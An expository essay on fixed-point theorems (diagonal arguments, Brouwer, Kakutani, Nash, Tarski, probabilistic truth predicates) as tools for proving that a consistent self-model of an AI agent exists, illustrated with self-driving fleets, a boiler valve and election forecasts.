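# Fixed-point constructions that guarantee a consistent self-model exists

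## Why an agent cannot simply be put inside its own world model

In the theory of agents that reason about themselves, a fixed-point construction is a proof that at least one prediction of an agent's behaviour stays true after the agent reads it. Such a proof is needed because a prediction can change what it predicts. For example, if a radio station warns of a jam on the bridge, drivers may take the tunnel instead, and the jam never forms. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function maps to itself. Here, the function maps a forecast to the behaviour that results when the agent has that forecast, so a fixed point is a forecast that comes true. The tools for these proofs come from logic and game theory. They are relevant to AI safety because one approach uses a mathematical model of the world to try to prove that an AI system is safe, and the system is itself part of that world.

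### The parts of a safety proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that passing tests is not enough reason to trust a safety-critical system, since testers can miss failures, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the agent and its surroundings behave. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks a proof or certificate that the agent's policy, the rule or program by which it chooses its actions, meets the specification in the world model.

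Suppose a hundred self-driving cars cross a river every morning, by a bridge or a tunnel. They all run the same controller, which is the policy. The specification is that neither road may carry more than 70 of the cars in the same hour, so that ambulances can get through. The world model covers the two roads, the weather, the other traffic and the travel times. The verifier must show that the controller keeps the fleet within the limit, or put a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails.

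The formal definitions are worth a look, because the difficulty is already visible in them. In the appendix to their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues treat a policy as a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. (It returns a set so that the modeller can leave open what nobody can put odds on.) The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value.

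The policy is outside the world model m, which receives only the policy's actions, one at a time. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this kind dualistic and compare them to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons, sees pixels, and never has to think about himself as an object in the game.

### When the model has to contain the agent

The separation causes problems when something in the world responds to predictions of the agent's policy. It causes none for a thermostat, because a room does not respond to predictions of what the thermostat will do.

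People change their behaviour in response to an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, after which a failure rate measured over a million test miles may no longer hold. The definition above still works if drivers react only to what the cars have already done, because the modeller can add a record of past actions to the state and leave m unchanged. But if drivers react to what they expect the cars to do next, and base that expectation on a better source than the record, such as the published code or a forecasting service, then the next state depends on the policy itself. The modeller then has to include the policy, or a forecast of it, in the state, and that part of the world model is the self-model.

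Other programs can play the same role as the drivers. A rival fleet might run a copy of the controller to find out which road will be free. The agent can also play this role by predicting its own choices, as any planner does when its best move today depends on what it will choose tomorrow.

In the river example, suppose every car receives a forecast each morning of the probability that the controller will take the bridge. Because all the cars run the same controller, this probability is also the expected share of the fleet on the bridge. The controller takes the emptier road, so it picks the tunnel if the forecast is above one half and the bridge if it is below. A verifier cannot leave the forecast out of the world model, because the forecast determines how many cars take the bridge, and Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

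One obstacle to writing the agent into the model is size. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, so the agent would need a self-model as big as itself. For verification, this is probably a lesser worry than the contradiction that would remain even with unlimited memory. The verifier can run on a larger computer than the agent does, and storing a complete description of a program is much easier than working out everything it will do, because a short program can have very long consequences.

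### A program that does the opposite

The contradiction comes from a diagonal argument, which rules out a perfect predictor by building a program that does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. Here 1 means "bridge" and 0 means "tunnel". Suppose a predictor P takes the source code of any other program, always stops with an answer of 0 or 1, and is right about every program that returns 0 or 1.

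1. Write a program D that begins by obtaining its own source code, d.
2. D runs P on d and receives the forecast P(d), which is 0 or 1.
3. D returns 1 − P(d).
4. Since P always stops, D stops as well. So P has to be right about D, which means that D returns P(d).
5. But D returns 1 − P(d), and neither 0 nor 1 equals one minus itself. There is no such P.

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, permits Step 1: for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code. The program stores a quoted copy of its instructions as data. It rebuilds its complete text by writing that copy out twice, once as instructions and once inside quotation marks.

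The argument doesn't depend on how P works, so more computing power and better training data don't help. A system can also behave exactly like D without being designed to defy forecasts. The fleet does so if its cars can receive only "bridge" or "tunnel" as a forecast. Because the controller avoids traffic, it sends all hundred cars to the tunnel when the forecast is "bridge" and to the bridge when the forecast is "tunnel".

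The argument depends on D receiving the forecast and being free to respond to it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent has decided to do the opposite of whatever it hears, the predictor must either be inaccurate or withhold its prediction from the agent. A verifier could therefore forecast the cars correctly if it kept the forecast secret. This doesn't help in the river example, because the cars read a forecast every morning and the world model has to contain the one they read. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to a map of a road still under construction, whose builders consult the map and then build the road so as to prove it wrong.

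### Why running the code does not help

An obvious reply is that nobody needs a clever predictor. The controller's code is available, so why not run it and see?

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. Each program must play either heads or tails, but no pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting each other accurately and playing to win. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first would have predicted that and played tails too.

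Computationally, the paradox appears as a program that never finishes. The first player runs the second player's code to see its move. That code begins by running the first player's code, which begins by running the second player's, and so on, so neither simulation ever returns a move. A car controller that tries to forecast its own behavior by running its own code has the same problem, even without an opponent.

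An engineer would cap the depth. Suppose the controller simulates itself to ten levels, and the innermost level, which has nothing to simulate, returns "bridge" by default. The level above it then picks the tunnel, the next picks the bridge, and the choices alternate all the way up. The program now stops, but every level above the innermost, including the top level that drives the car, does the opposite of what the level beneath it forecasts. Raising the cap to eleven changes which road the car takes, but the forecast is still wrong.

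A more powerful machine does not break the loop. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can decide this, and a machine with one can predict any ordinary program, including those that run forever. But Fallenstein and colleagues note that such a machine cannot in general predict another machine with a halting oracle, and a controller that consults the oracle is a machine of that kind. A stronger oracle could handle programs that use the first one, but not a controller that consults the stronger oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe a hierarchy of machine types in which each type can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own. The diagonal argument applies at every level, with the new oracle in place of P.

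### The same argument about sentences

Logicians know an older form of this argument, which uses the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then its claim holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then its claim also holds, so it is true.

In 1935 Alfred Tarski published a theorem about formal languages that rests on this sentence. He required any adequate truth predicate T, a symbol meant to express "is true" inside the language, to satisfy what logicians now call Schema T:

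φ ↔ T⟨φ⟩ for every sentence φ,

where ⟨φ⟩ is a name for φ (in arithmetic, a code number). Tarski's undefinability theorem is that any theory which extends first-order arithmetic and contains Schema T is inconsistent: one can prove a contradiction in it.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses the diagonal lemma. By this lemma, every formula φ(x) has a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to φ⟨ψ⟩, so ψ in effect attributes the property φ to itself. Applying the lemma to "x is not true" gives a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩. Schema T gives λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩, and together these yield the contradiction T⟨λ⟩ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩.

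Every step has a counterpart in the argument about programs.

| Programs | Sentences |
|---|---|
| the output of D, 1 or 0 | the truth value of λ |
| the predictor P | the truth predicate T |
| Kleene's theorem, which gives D its own code | the diagonal lemma, which gives λ a way to refer to itself |
| P is right about D: the output is P(d) | Schema T: λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩ |
| D does the opposite: the output is 1 − P(d) | the liar: λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩ |

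Both columns lead to the equation v = 1 − v, which has no solution when v must be 0 or 1. The "one minus" causes the problem, since self-reference on its own can be harmless. For example, the sentence "This sentence is true" gives v = v, which both values satisfy.

The same thing can happen in the river example if the cars follow the crowd, perhaps to save energy by driving in a convoy. The cars then go to whichever crossing is forecast, bridge or tunnel. Either forecast would be accurate, so whoever issues the forecast decides where the cars go. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a danger in its own right, because a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true.

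### Letting the answer be a probability

The equation v = 1 − v has no solution if v must be 0 or 1, but v = 1/2 solves it if v can also lie between them. All the constructions in this field use this fact by letting the answer be a probability.

Game theory solved a version of this problem first. In Matching Pennies, if each player shows heads with probability one half, neither can gain by switching, even if they know the other's odds. A stable combination of strategies like this is called a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem extends the idea from games to a wide class of equations. Probabilistic truth predicates apply the idea to sentences, and reflective oracles apply it to programs by answering some questions at random.

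For the fleet, the consistent forecast is 0.5. At that value the two roads are equally attractive, so the controller loses nothing by tossing a fair coin in each car. Each car then takes the bridge with probability 0.5, as forecast.

The coin matters as much as the fractional forecast. Suppose the controller is deterministic and breaks ties in favour of the bridge. Any forecast of 0.5 or lower then puts every car on the bridge, so the true share is 1. Any higher forecast puts every car in the tunnel, so the true share is 0, and no forecast from 0 to 1 is correct. Even a forecaster who may name any probability therefore fails against an agent that switches abruptly between actions, unless the agent can randomize at the point where it switches.

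A probability of one half can support a safety guarantee about the fleet, even though it is useless for predicting where a particular car will go. If a hundred cars toss fair coins independently, the chance that more than 70 end up on the same road is about 3 in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues want this sort of bound from a verifier, and it follows from the forecast of 0.5 if that forecast is true.

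### Existence, computation and conformity

That proviso combines three separate questions: whether a consistent self-prediction (a forecast that is true of the agent that has it) exists, whether anybody can compute it, and whether the deployed agent conforms to it.

In the river example, a consistent forecast exists, and one line of algebra finds it. Conformity, however, depends on what happens on the road. Suppose the forecasting service is slightly off one morning and sends out 0.51. Every controller then receives a forecast that the bridge will be slightly fuller than the tunnel, and all hundred cars take the tunnel. The fleet is certain to break the limit of 70, although the calculated odds were 3 in 100,000. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to a fleet that receives a forecast of 0.5.

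Whether a consistent forecast exists, whether it can be computed, and whether people reach it are separate questions. A proof can establish that a consistent forecast exists without giving a method for finding it. Commuters may settle into an even split between two roads by habit, without anyone computing it.

The conformity question is whether the self-model is a sound abstraction, which engineers have to ask about any model they use in proofs. A sound abstraction is a simplified description that includes every behaviour the real system can show, so if the description is proved safe, the system is safe too. For example, "the train takes between 50 and 70 minutes" is a sound abstraction of a railway journey if every run falls within that range. A passenger whose connection works for every time in the range will then catch it, whatever causes a delay. A self-model that fixes the share of cars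 on the bridge at 0.5 is sound only if the real fleet never departs from that share, and one wrong digit in the morning's forecast is enough to make it do so.

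## Writing self-prediction as an equation and checking that it has a solution

Let the self-prediction map F be the function that takes a forecast to the behaviour it produces. A consistent forecast is a solution of the equation x = F(x). If the description of the agent leaves several behaviours open, F is a set-valued map, F(x) is the set of behaviours the agent may show given the forecast x, and the condition becomes x ∈ F(x).

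### Three controllers and a valve

A simpler example than the river, with one controller and one valve, is enough for the mathematics. The controller operates a boiler's relief valve, which lets out steam when pressure builds up. Every minute, a forecasting program publishes x, the probability that the controller will open the valve in the next minute. The controller reads x and then opens the valve with probability F(x).

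A contrarian controller opens the valve if x is below 0.5 and keeps it shut if x is above 0.5. This can be sensible if the burner also receives the forecast and cuts its flame when the valve is likely to open, because a high forecast then leaves little pressure to release. When x is 0.5, the two actions are equally good, and the controller may open the valve with any probability from 0 to 1.

A conformer does the reverse and opens the valve when it is forecast to open it. For example, the released steam might need a running condenser, which the staff start only when the valve is likely to open. A damped controller responds gradually, with F(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, so it opens the valve with probability 0.9 if the forecast is 0 and 0.1 if the forecast is 1.

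| Controller | F(x) for x below 0.5 | F(0.5) | F(x) for x above 0.5 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conformer | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Damped | 0.9 − 0.8x | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.8x | 0.5 |

The contrarian works the same way as the fleet's controller, so only a forecast of 0.5 can come true. The conformer, like the cars in convoy, makes a forecast of 0 or 1 true by following it. It also makes 0.5 true if it tosses a fair coin when the forecast is 0.5. Which of the three to expect is a separate problem. For the damped controller, x = 0.9 − 0.8x gives 1.8x = 0.9, so x = 0.5.

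We don't need a theorem to check whether equations this small have a solution. But for an agent with thousands of possible actions in thousands of situations, a verifier would like to infer from general properties of F that a solution exists.

### Brouwer's theorem

L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers agents that respond gradually. If S is a non-empty, compact, convex set in ordinary finite-dimensional space, then every continuous function from S to itself has at least one fixed point. Compact means the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Convex means the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. For example, the interval from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is compact and convex.

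In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon illustrated the one-dimensional case with a drawing, which *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reproduces. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting behaviour up the side. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of F starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. An unbroken graph must therefore meet the diagonal. The damped controller's line, for example, starts at a height of 0.9, ends at 0.1 and crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

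The forecast for a boiler with ten valves is a point in a ten-dimensional cube, which can't be drawn, but Brouwer's theorem still applies.

The damped controller has only one fixed point because F multiplies every distance by 0.8. Two forecasts that differ by 0.1, for example, lead to behaviours that differ by 0.08. If there were two fixed points, F would have to leave the distance between them unchanged, which it cannot do. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point for any map from a complete metric space to itself that multiplies distances by at most some constant below 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) applies the theorem to forecasts whose influence on the world is damped in this way.

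### Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the contrarian, whose behaviour jumps from 1 to 0. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to set-valued maps. Let S again be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F assign to each x in S a subset F(x) of S. Suppose that

- F(x) is non-empty and convex for every x, and
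- the graph of F is closed: if xₙ → x and yₙ → y, with each yₙ in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x).

Then some x in S satisfies x ∈ F(x).

The contrarian meets every condition. Its possible forecasts form the interval from 0 to 1. Its values are the single point 1, the single point 0 and the whole interval, all of which are non-empty and convex (a single point counts as convex). Its graph runs along the top of the square to x = 0.5, drops straight down to the bottom, then runs along the bottom to the right edge. The graph approaches the top of the vertical stretch as x approaches 0.5 from the left, and the bottom as x approaches 0.5 from the right. It contains both limits, so it is closed. The vertical stretch crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

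Kakutani's proof approximates the map F with continuous functions, and we can follow it on the contrarian. Suppose we pick one permitted behaviour at each of the forecasts 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, say 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a continuous function, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, in this case 0.6. With points every 0.01, the fixed point is about 0.505, and it tends to 0.5 as the spacing shrinks. Each of these fixed points is a weighted average of the behaviours at the two neighbouring points, 1 and 0, and the weights tend to one half each. The limit is a fixed point of F because the graph of F is closed, so F(0.5) contains both 1 and 0, and F(0.5) is convex, so it also contains their average, 0.5.

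### What happens without each condition

Most of the conditions sound like technicalities, but without any one of them the solution can vanish.

- **The set of forecasts includes its boundary.** Suppose the forecaster has a rule never to publish a probability of exactly 0, and the controller opens the valve half as often as forecast, so that F(x) = x/2. The only solution is 0, the one forecast that the rule forbids.
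- **The set is bounded.** Let the forecast be the number of times the valve will open this year, with no upper limit, and let the controller always open it once more than forecast. Then F(x) = x + 1, which has no fixed point.
- **The set is convex.** Let the forecast be a time on a 24-hour clock, and let the controller open the valve six hours after that time. The response is continuous, and every forecast is wrong. A clock face is a circle without its inside, so straight lines between its points leave the set. The predictor that could answer only 0 or 1 had the same trouble, because nothing lay between its two answers.
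- **F(x) is never empty.** Suppose the contrarian's program crashes when x is exactly 0.5. There is then no behaviour for the forecast of 0.5 to match, and every other forecast was wrong already.

A closed graph and convex values matter most for the contrarian, and one without the other is not enough. Suppose its controller follows the rule "open if x is at most 0.5, otherwise stay shut", which breaks the tie at 0.5 in favour of opening. Like the fleet that broke ties in favour of the bridge, this controller has no fixed point. Each F(x) is a single point and therefore convex, but the graph is not closed, because the behaviour is 0 for x just above 0.5 and the only permitted behaviour at 0.5 is 1.

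A verifier could try to fix this by allowing both actions at the tie, perhaps because electrical noise in the last digit of x might push the program either way. Then F(0.5) contains 0 and 1, which closes the graph. But it contains nothing in between, so it isn't convex, and a forecast of 0.5 still matches no permitted behaviour. For F to have a closed graph and convex values, F(0.5) must contain 0, 1 and every probability between them.

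Convexity is therefore an assumption about the agent's code, namely that the controller can randomize where it is indifferent. This ability alone doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, because a real program responds to a forecast of 0.5 in one particular way. If it opens the valve with probability 0.3, the forecast of 0.5 is false. A forecast of 0.3 is also false, because the contrarian then opens the valve for certain. A correct forecast exists only if the program opens the valve with probability 0.5 at the tie. When a verifier writes "anything from 0 to 1" at the tie, this describes a family of programs, and Kakutani's theorem proves that a forecast of 0.5 is true of at least one of them. Someone still has to check the code to see whether the deployed controller is such a program.

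Convexity is just as substantial an assumption in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2020) concerns models whose deployment changes the data they predict, as a loan-scoring model might when applicants change their behavior to raise their scores. A model is stable if it best fits the data that its own deployment produces. The proof that a stable model exists applies Kakutani's theorem to the map from each deployed model to the set of models that best fit the resulting data. That set is convex because the proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that averaging two models' parameters never gives a larger loss than the average of their losses. Neural network losses are generally not convex in the parameters, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

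A fixed point can exist even when behaviour jumps. Suppose a controller opens the valve with probability 0.9 for forecasts below 0.3 and 0.6 for all others. Its behaviour jumps at 0.3, but forecasts on both sides of the jump are too low, and 0.6 is a fixed point. *A Fixed Point Theorem for Discontinuous Functions* generalizes this to many dimensions. Roughly, a fixed point exists if forecasts close to any wrong forecast never err in opposing directions. The contrarian with a careless tie-break fails this condition at 0.5, because forecasts just below 0.5 are too low and forecasts just above it are too high.

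### Nash's proof and Matching Pennies

In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has an equilibrium, provided that players may randomize. He combined everyone's strategies into one point and mapped that point to the set of best replies to it. A fixed point, where every player is playing a best reply to the others, is a Nash equilibrium.

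Matching Pennies, which Fallenstein and colleagues used in their argument against deterministic players, illustrates the proof. Ann wants the coins to match and shows heads with probability p, while Bob wants them to differ and shows heads with probability q.

1. Ann wins with probability q if she shows heads and 1 − q if she shows tails. Her best reply is p = 1 if q is above 0.5, p = 0 if q is below 0.5, and any p at all if q is 0.5.
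2. Bob wins with probability 1 − p if he shows heads and p if he shows tails. His best reply is q = 0 if p is above 0.5, q = 1 if p is below 0.5, and any q if p is 0.5.
3. The pair (p, q) is a point in a square with sides of length 1, which is compact and convex. The map takes it to the set of all pairs that combine a best reply for Ann with a best reply for Bob.
4. This set is never empty, because one of two options is always at least as good as the other. It is convex, because if heads and tails win equally often, so does any mixture of them. The graph is closed, because the chances of winning vary continuously with p and q, so a reply that is best all along a sequence is still best at its limit.
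5. By Kakutani's theorem there is a fixed point. If q were above 0.5, Ann would play p = 1, and Bob would answer with q = 0, which is not above 0.5. If q were below 0.5, Ann would play p = 0, and Bob would answer with q = 1. So q is 0.5. Bob is content with 0.5 only if p is 0.5 as well.

Bob replies to Ann's strategy p, and Ann's reply to Bob gives a new value of p. If p is below 0.5, Bob shows heads and Ann answers with heads, so p becomes 1. If p is above 0.5, it becomes 0. If p is exactly 0.5, the new value can be anything from 0 to 1. This is the contrarian's map, so a Matching Pennies player facing a perfect predictor is in the same position as the controller with the valve.

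Game theorists rarely worry about convexity because, as Step 4 shows, it follows from the rule that an indifferent player may choose any mixture. But they disagree about what a mixture means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the question is whether players really use a randomizing device to choose, or whether the probabilities only express the opponents' uncertainty about a choice that is already definite. On the second reading, the controller has a definite rule for ties and "0.5" only expresses the verifier's ignorance of it, so the valve either always opens when the forecast is 0.5 or never does.

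### Forecasts made of infinitely many numbers

Kakutani's theorem covers forecasts that consist of finitely many numbers. A forecast for a valve that can open to any angle between 0 and 90 degrees needs infinitely many, because it has to spread probability over a continuum of angles. So does a forecast that covers every sentence of a language or every possible program.

In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, but in infinite dimensions these conditions are not enough. Suppose a forecast gives the probability that the controller will first open the valve on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on without end. The controller always waits one day longer than forecast, so each day's probability moves to the next day. A consistent forecast would have to give day 1 a probability of zero, because the controller never opens the valve then. Day 2's probability comes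 from day 1, so it must be zero too, and the same holds for every later day. The probabilities then add up to 0 instead of 1, so no consistent forecast exists. The map is continuous, and the set of forecasts is convex, bounded and closed in the usual sense, but the set is not compact because probability can keep moving to later days without limit.

If we add "never" to the example as a possible outcome, and count later days as closer to "never" than earlier ones, then the set of forecasts is compact and the forecast that the valve will never open is consistent.

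Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg independently proved the general theorem in 1952. F must still have a closed graph and non-empty, closed, convex values, as in Kakutani's theorem, but S can be any non-empty, compact, convex set in a locally convex Hausdorff space. Such a space can have infinitely many dimensions. Its points can be added and scaled, distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. Glicksberg (1952) used the theorem to show that equilibria exist in games where players choose from a continuum of actions and payoffs vary continuously.

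A self-model can cover infinitely many situations at once, which is useful to a verifier, but this requires choosing what it means for two forecasts to be close. S is not compact if the definition of closeness is too strict, while a definition that is too loose can let small changes in the forecast produce large changes in behaviour, so the graph of F may no longer be closed.

### The forecasters of 1954

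Social scientists encountered the problem of self-defeating forecasts long before anyone wrote a self-prediction map for a program. Oskar Morgenstern discussed it in 1928, and according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon learned of it from Friedrich Hayek. A forecaster who publishes a prediction has to allow for the public's reaction to it, but the corrected prediction provokes its own reaction, which calls for another correction, and so on. This regress led some to conclude that a published prediction about society could be correct only by luck.

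Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used Brouwer's theorem to show that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Simon did the same for election polls that year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the people affected don't see. In their example, suppliers decide how much to produce after reading a price forecast P, so the eventual price is p = R(P). Suppose, with invented numbers, that R(P) = 300 − P/2 for prices between $0 and $300. A forecast of $300 leads farmers to plant so much wheat that it sells for $150, while a forecast of $200 leads to a price of $200. If R is continuous and prices stay within bounds, at least one forecast always matches the price it leads to.

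The proof doesn't depend on the corrections settling down. A forecaster who starts by telling the contrarian "0" sees the valve open, corrects the forecast to 1, sees the valve stay shut, corrects it back to 0 and never stops, although 0.5 was available all along. (Finding such a forecast was a problem that the papers of 1954 left open.)

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much the forecaster has to know. R depends on every equation in the model of the market, including the extent to which suppliers believe the forecast. If they believe it less, R changes, and so does the forecast that comes true. Similarly, in the valve example, F depends on the weight the controller gives the forecast, so a software update that alters the weight changes F and its fixed point. Palacio-Vera also divides the public into "hermits" and "trackers".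 Hermits, like the contrarian, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do to avoid a traffic jam. Trackers, like the conformer, do the same as others, as depositors do in a bank run.

It is harder to say whether real reactions meet the conditions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics accept the 1954 mathematics but think it almost never applies, on the grounds that people do not react continuously.

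### Finitely many voters

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert made a more basic objection to Simon's proof. He argued that an electorate has finitely many voters, so the result moves in steps of one vote and Simon could not treat it as a continuous variable. Without continuity, Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Aubert also doubted that pure mathematics could establish a fact about elections, and he thought the proof redundant because published election forecasts had already come true. A companion paper, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argued that Simon's case depended mainly on assumptions about how people behave, not on the mathematics. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

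Aubert was right that the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, and its conclusion can also fail. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and they favour the underdog so that if the published forecast gives a candidate k votes, she gets 1,001 − k. An exact forecast would need k = 500.5, but the number of votes must be whole.

How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose that raising the published figure by one vote never changes the result by more than L votes. A forecast of zero votes cannot be too high, and a forecast of 1,001 cannot be too low. If no forecast is exactly right, then raising the figure from zero one vote at a time must at some step take it from too low to too high. The error changes by at most L + 1 votes at that step, so one of the two forecasts is off by no more than (L + 1)/2 votes. In the underdog example L is 1, and some forecast is wrong by only one vote in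 1,001. Simon's conclusion therefore still nearly holds for predicting vote shares.

In the same example, every possible forecast names the wrong winner. A forecast of 500 votes or fewer leads to the candidate getting at least 501, and a forecast of 501 or more leads to her getting at most 500. Even the best forecast, which is off by only one vote, gets the winner wrong. Adding more voters doesn't help, because there is no outcome between winning and losing.

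Abrupt reactions cause much larger forecast errors than the counting of votes does. If all 1,001 voters behave like the contrarian and switch sides together when the forecast passes one half, L is 1,001 and the best available forecast is wrong by 501 votes.

The astronomer John Barrow took Aubert's side in his book *Impossibility*, and the economist Steven Durlauf replied in a review that this missed the point. In a letter to the newspaper that had printed the review, *In short*, Barrow (1998) insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right about a controller that can only open the valve or leave it shut. But if a controller has a source of randomness, the forecast is of the probability of the choice, which can vary almost continuously. A 32-bit random number generator produces probabilities in steps of about one in four billion. By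 the same counting argument as for the voters, a controller that reacts as gently as the damped one has a forecast accurate to within about one such step.

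## Choosing a construction for sentences: probabilistic truth predicates

Many verifiers write the world model as axioms in a formal language and reason about it by proving sentences. A forecast then has to give a probability to every sentence of the language, including sentences about those same probabilities. Tarski's theorem says that such a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. In a 2013 draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that it can still contain a probabilistic truth predicate, a symbol for the probability that the theory itself gives to each sentence. The symbol matches those probabilities only to within an error smaller than any positive fraction.

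The authors wanted this for AI programs that rewrite themselves. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the draft, explains that, by Löb's theorem, a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. A program that builds a successor only after proving the successor's mathematics sound would therefore have to give each successor weaker mathematics than its own. The authors spent a week at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proving that one version of Christiano's idea after another could not work. They found the version that worked a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

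Logicians could already get around Tarski's theorem by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which includes part of the paper's introduction, objects that nothing in such a language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful properties become undefined along with the paradoxes. Giving a sentence a probability between 0 and 1 keeps more information than calling it undefined.

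### Coherent probabilities

Let L be a language that can express arithmetic and the rational numbers, and let T be a consistent set of axioms in L. A model of T is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold and every sentence is either true or false, so it amounts to one complete way things could be. An assignment P gives each sentence a number. It is coherent if there is a probability measure μ over models such that

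P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}) for every sentence φ.

In other words, P(φ) is the share of models, weighted by μ, in which φ is true.

An equivalent definition uses only rules about the values of P. Logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, logically equivalent sentences get the same value, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ. (The draft left out the rule about equivalent sentences, and *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide, expresses doubt that the other rules are enough without it.) To recover a measure from these rules, we go through a list of all sentences and build a theory at random. We add each sentence with the probability that P gives it, conditional on what the theory already contains, and otherwise add its negation. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ).

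The language L′ extends L with a symbol Pr, so that Pr⟨φ⟩ is a term for a number. Pr is meant to stand for P, but nothing so far connects the two. A coherent P could still assign probability 1 to both φ and the sentence "Pr⟨φ⟩ is not 1".

### The reflection principle

Christiano and colleagues connect them with a reflection principle. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr⟨φ⟩ < b) = 1.

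We say P is certain of a sentence if it gives that sentence probability 1. If P(φ) is 0.2137, for example, then P is certain that Pr⟨φ⟩ lies between 0.21 and 0.22, and also between 0.2136 and 0.2138. The bounds can be below 0 or above 1. If P(φ) is 1, it lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so P is certain that Pr⟨φ⟩ is above 0.99.

It matters that φ can be any sentence of L′, including those that contain Pr. An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences of L, and a reader pointed out that this version was trivial, since an assignment whose only values are 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The authors replied that their proof covered L′ and that the statement was missing a prime mark.

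The open intervals keep the principle consistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "Pr⟨G⟩ < 0.3".

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. By the principle, P is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ < 0.3. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. Then P is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ > 0.3, so P(G) = 0, another contradiction.
3. So P(G) = 0.3. The principle now covers only intervals with 0.3 strictly inside them, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. P is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ lies in every one of these, but this leaves open on which side of 0.3 it lies.

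Since G is equivalent to "Pr⟨G⟩ < 0.3", models with a total weight of 0.3 put Pr⟨G⟩ just below 0.3, and the other models put it at 0.3 or just above. One reader of the announcement described the sentence to a friend who studied physics, who suggested a delta function around 30%, a distribution concentrated at a single point. Another reader recalled short-circuiting a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. He had expected it to oscillate, but it settled at a voltage in between.

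The sentence G shows why closed intervals cannot work. Step 3 would fail because the closed interval from 0.3 to 1 contains 0.3, so P would be certain that Pr⟨G⟩ ≥ 0.3, and P(G) would be 0. When a commenter suggested closed intervals, the reply was that the group had tried them "a fair bit, no luck so far".

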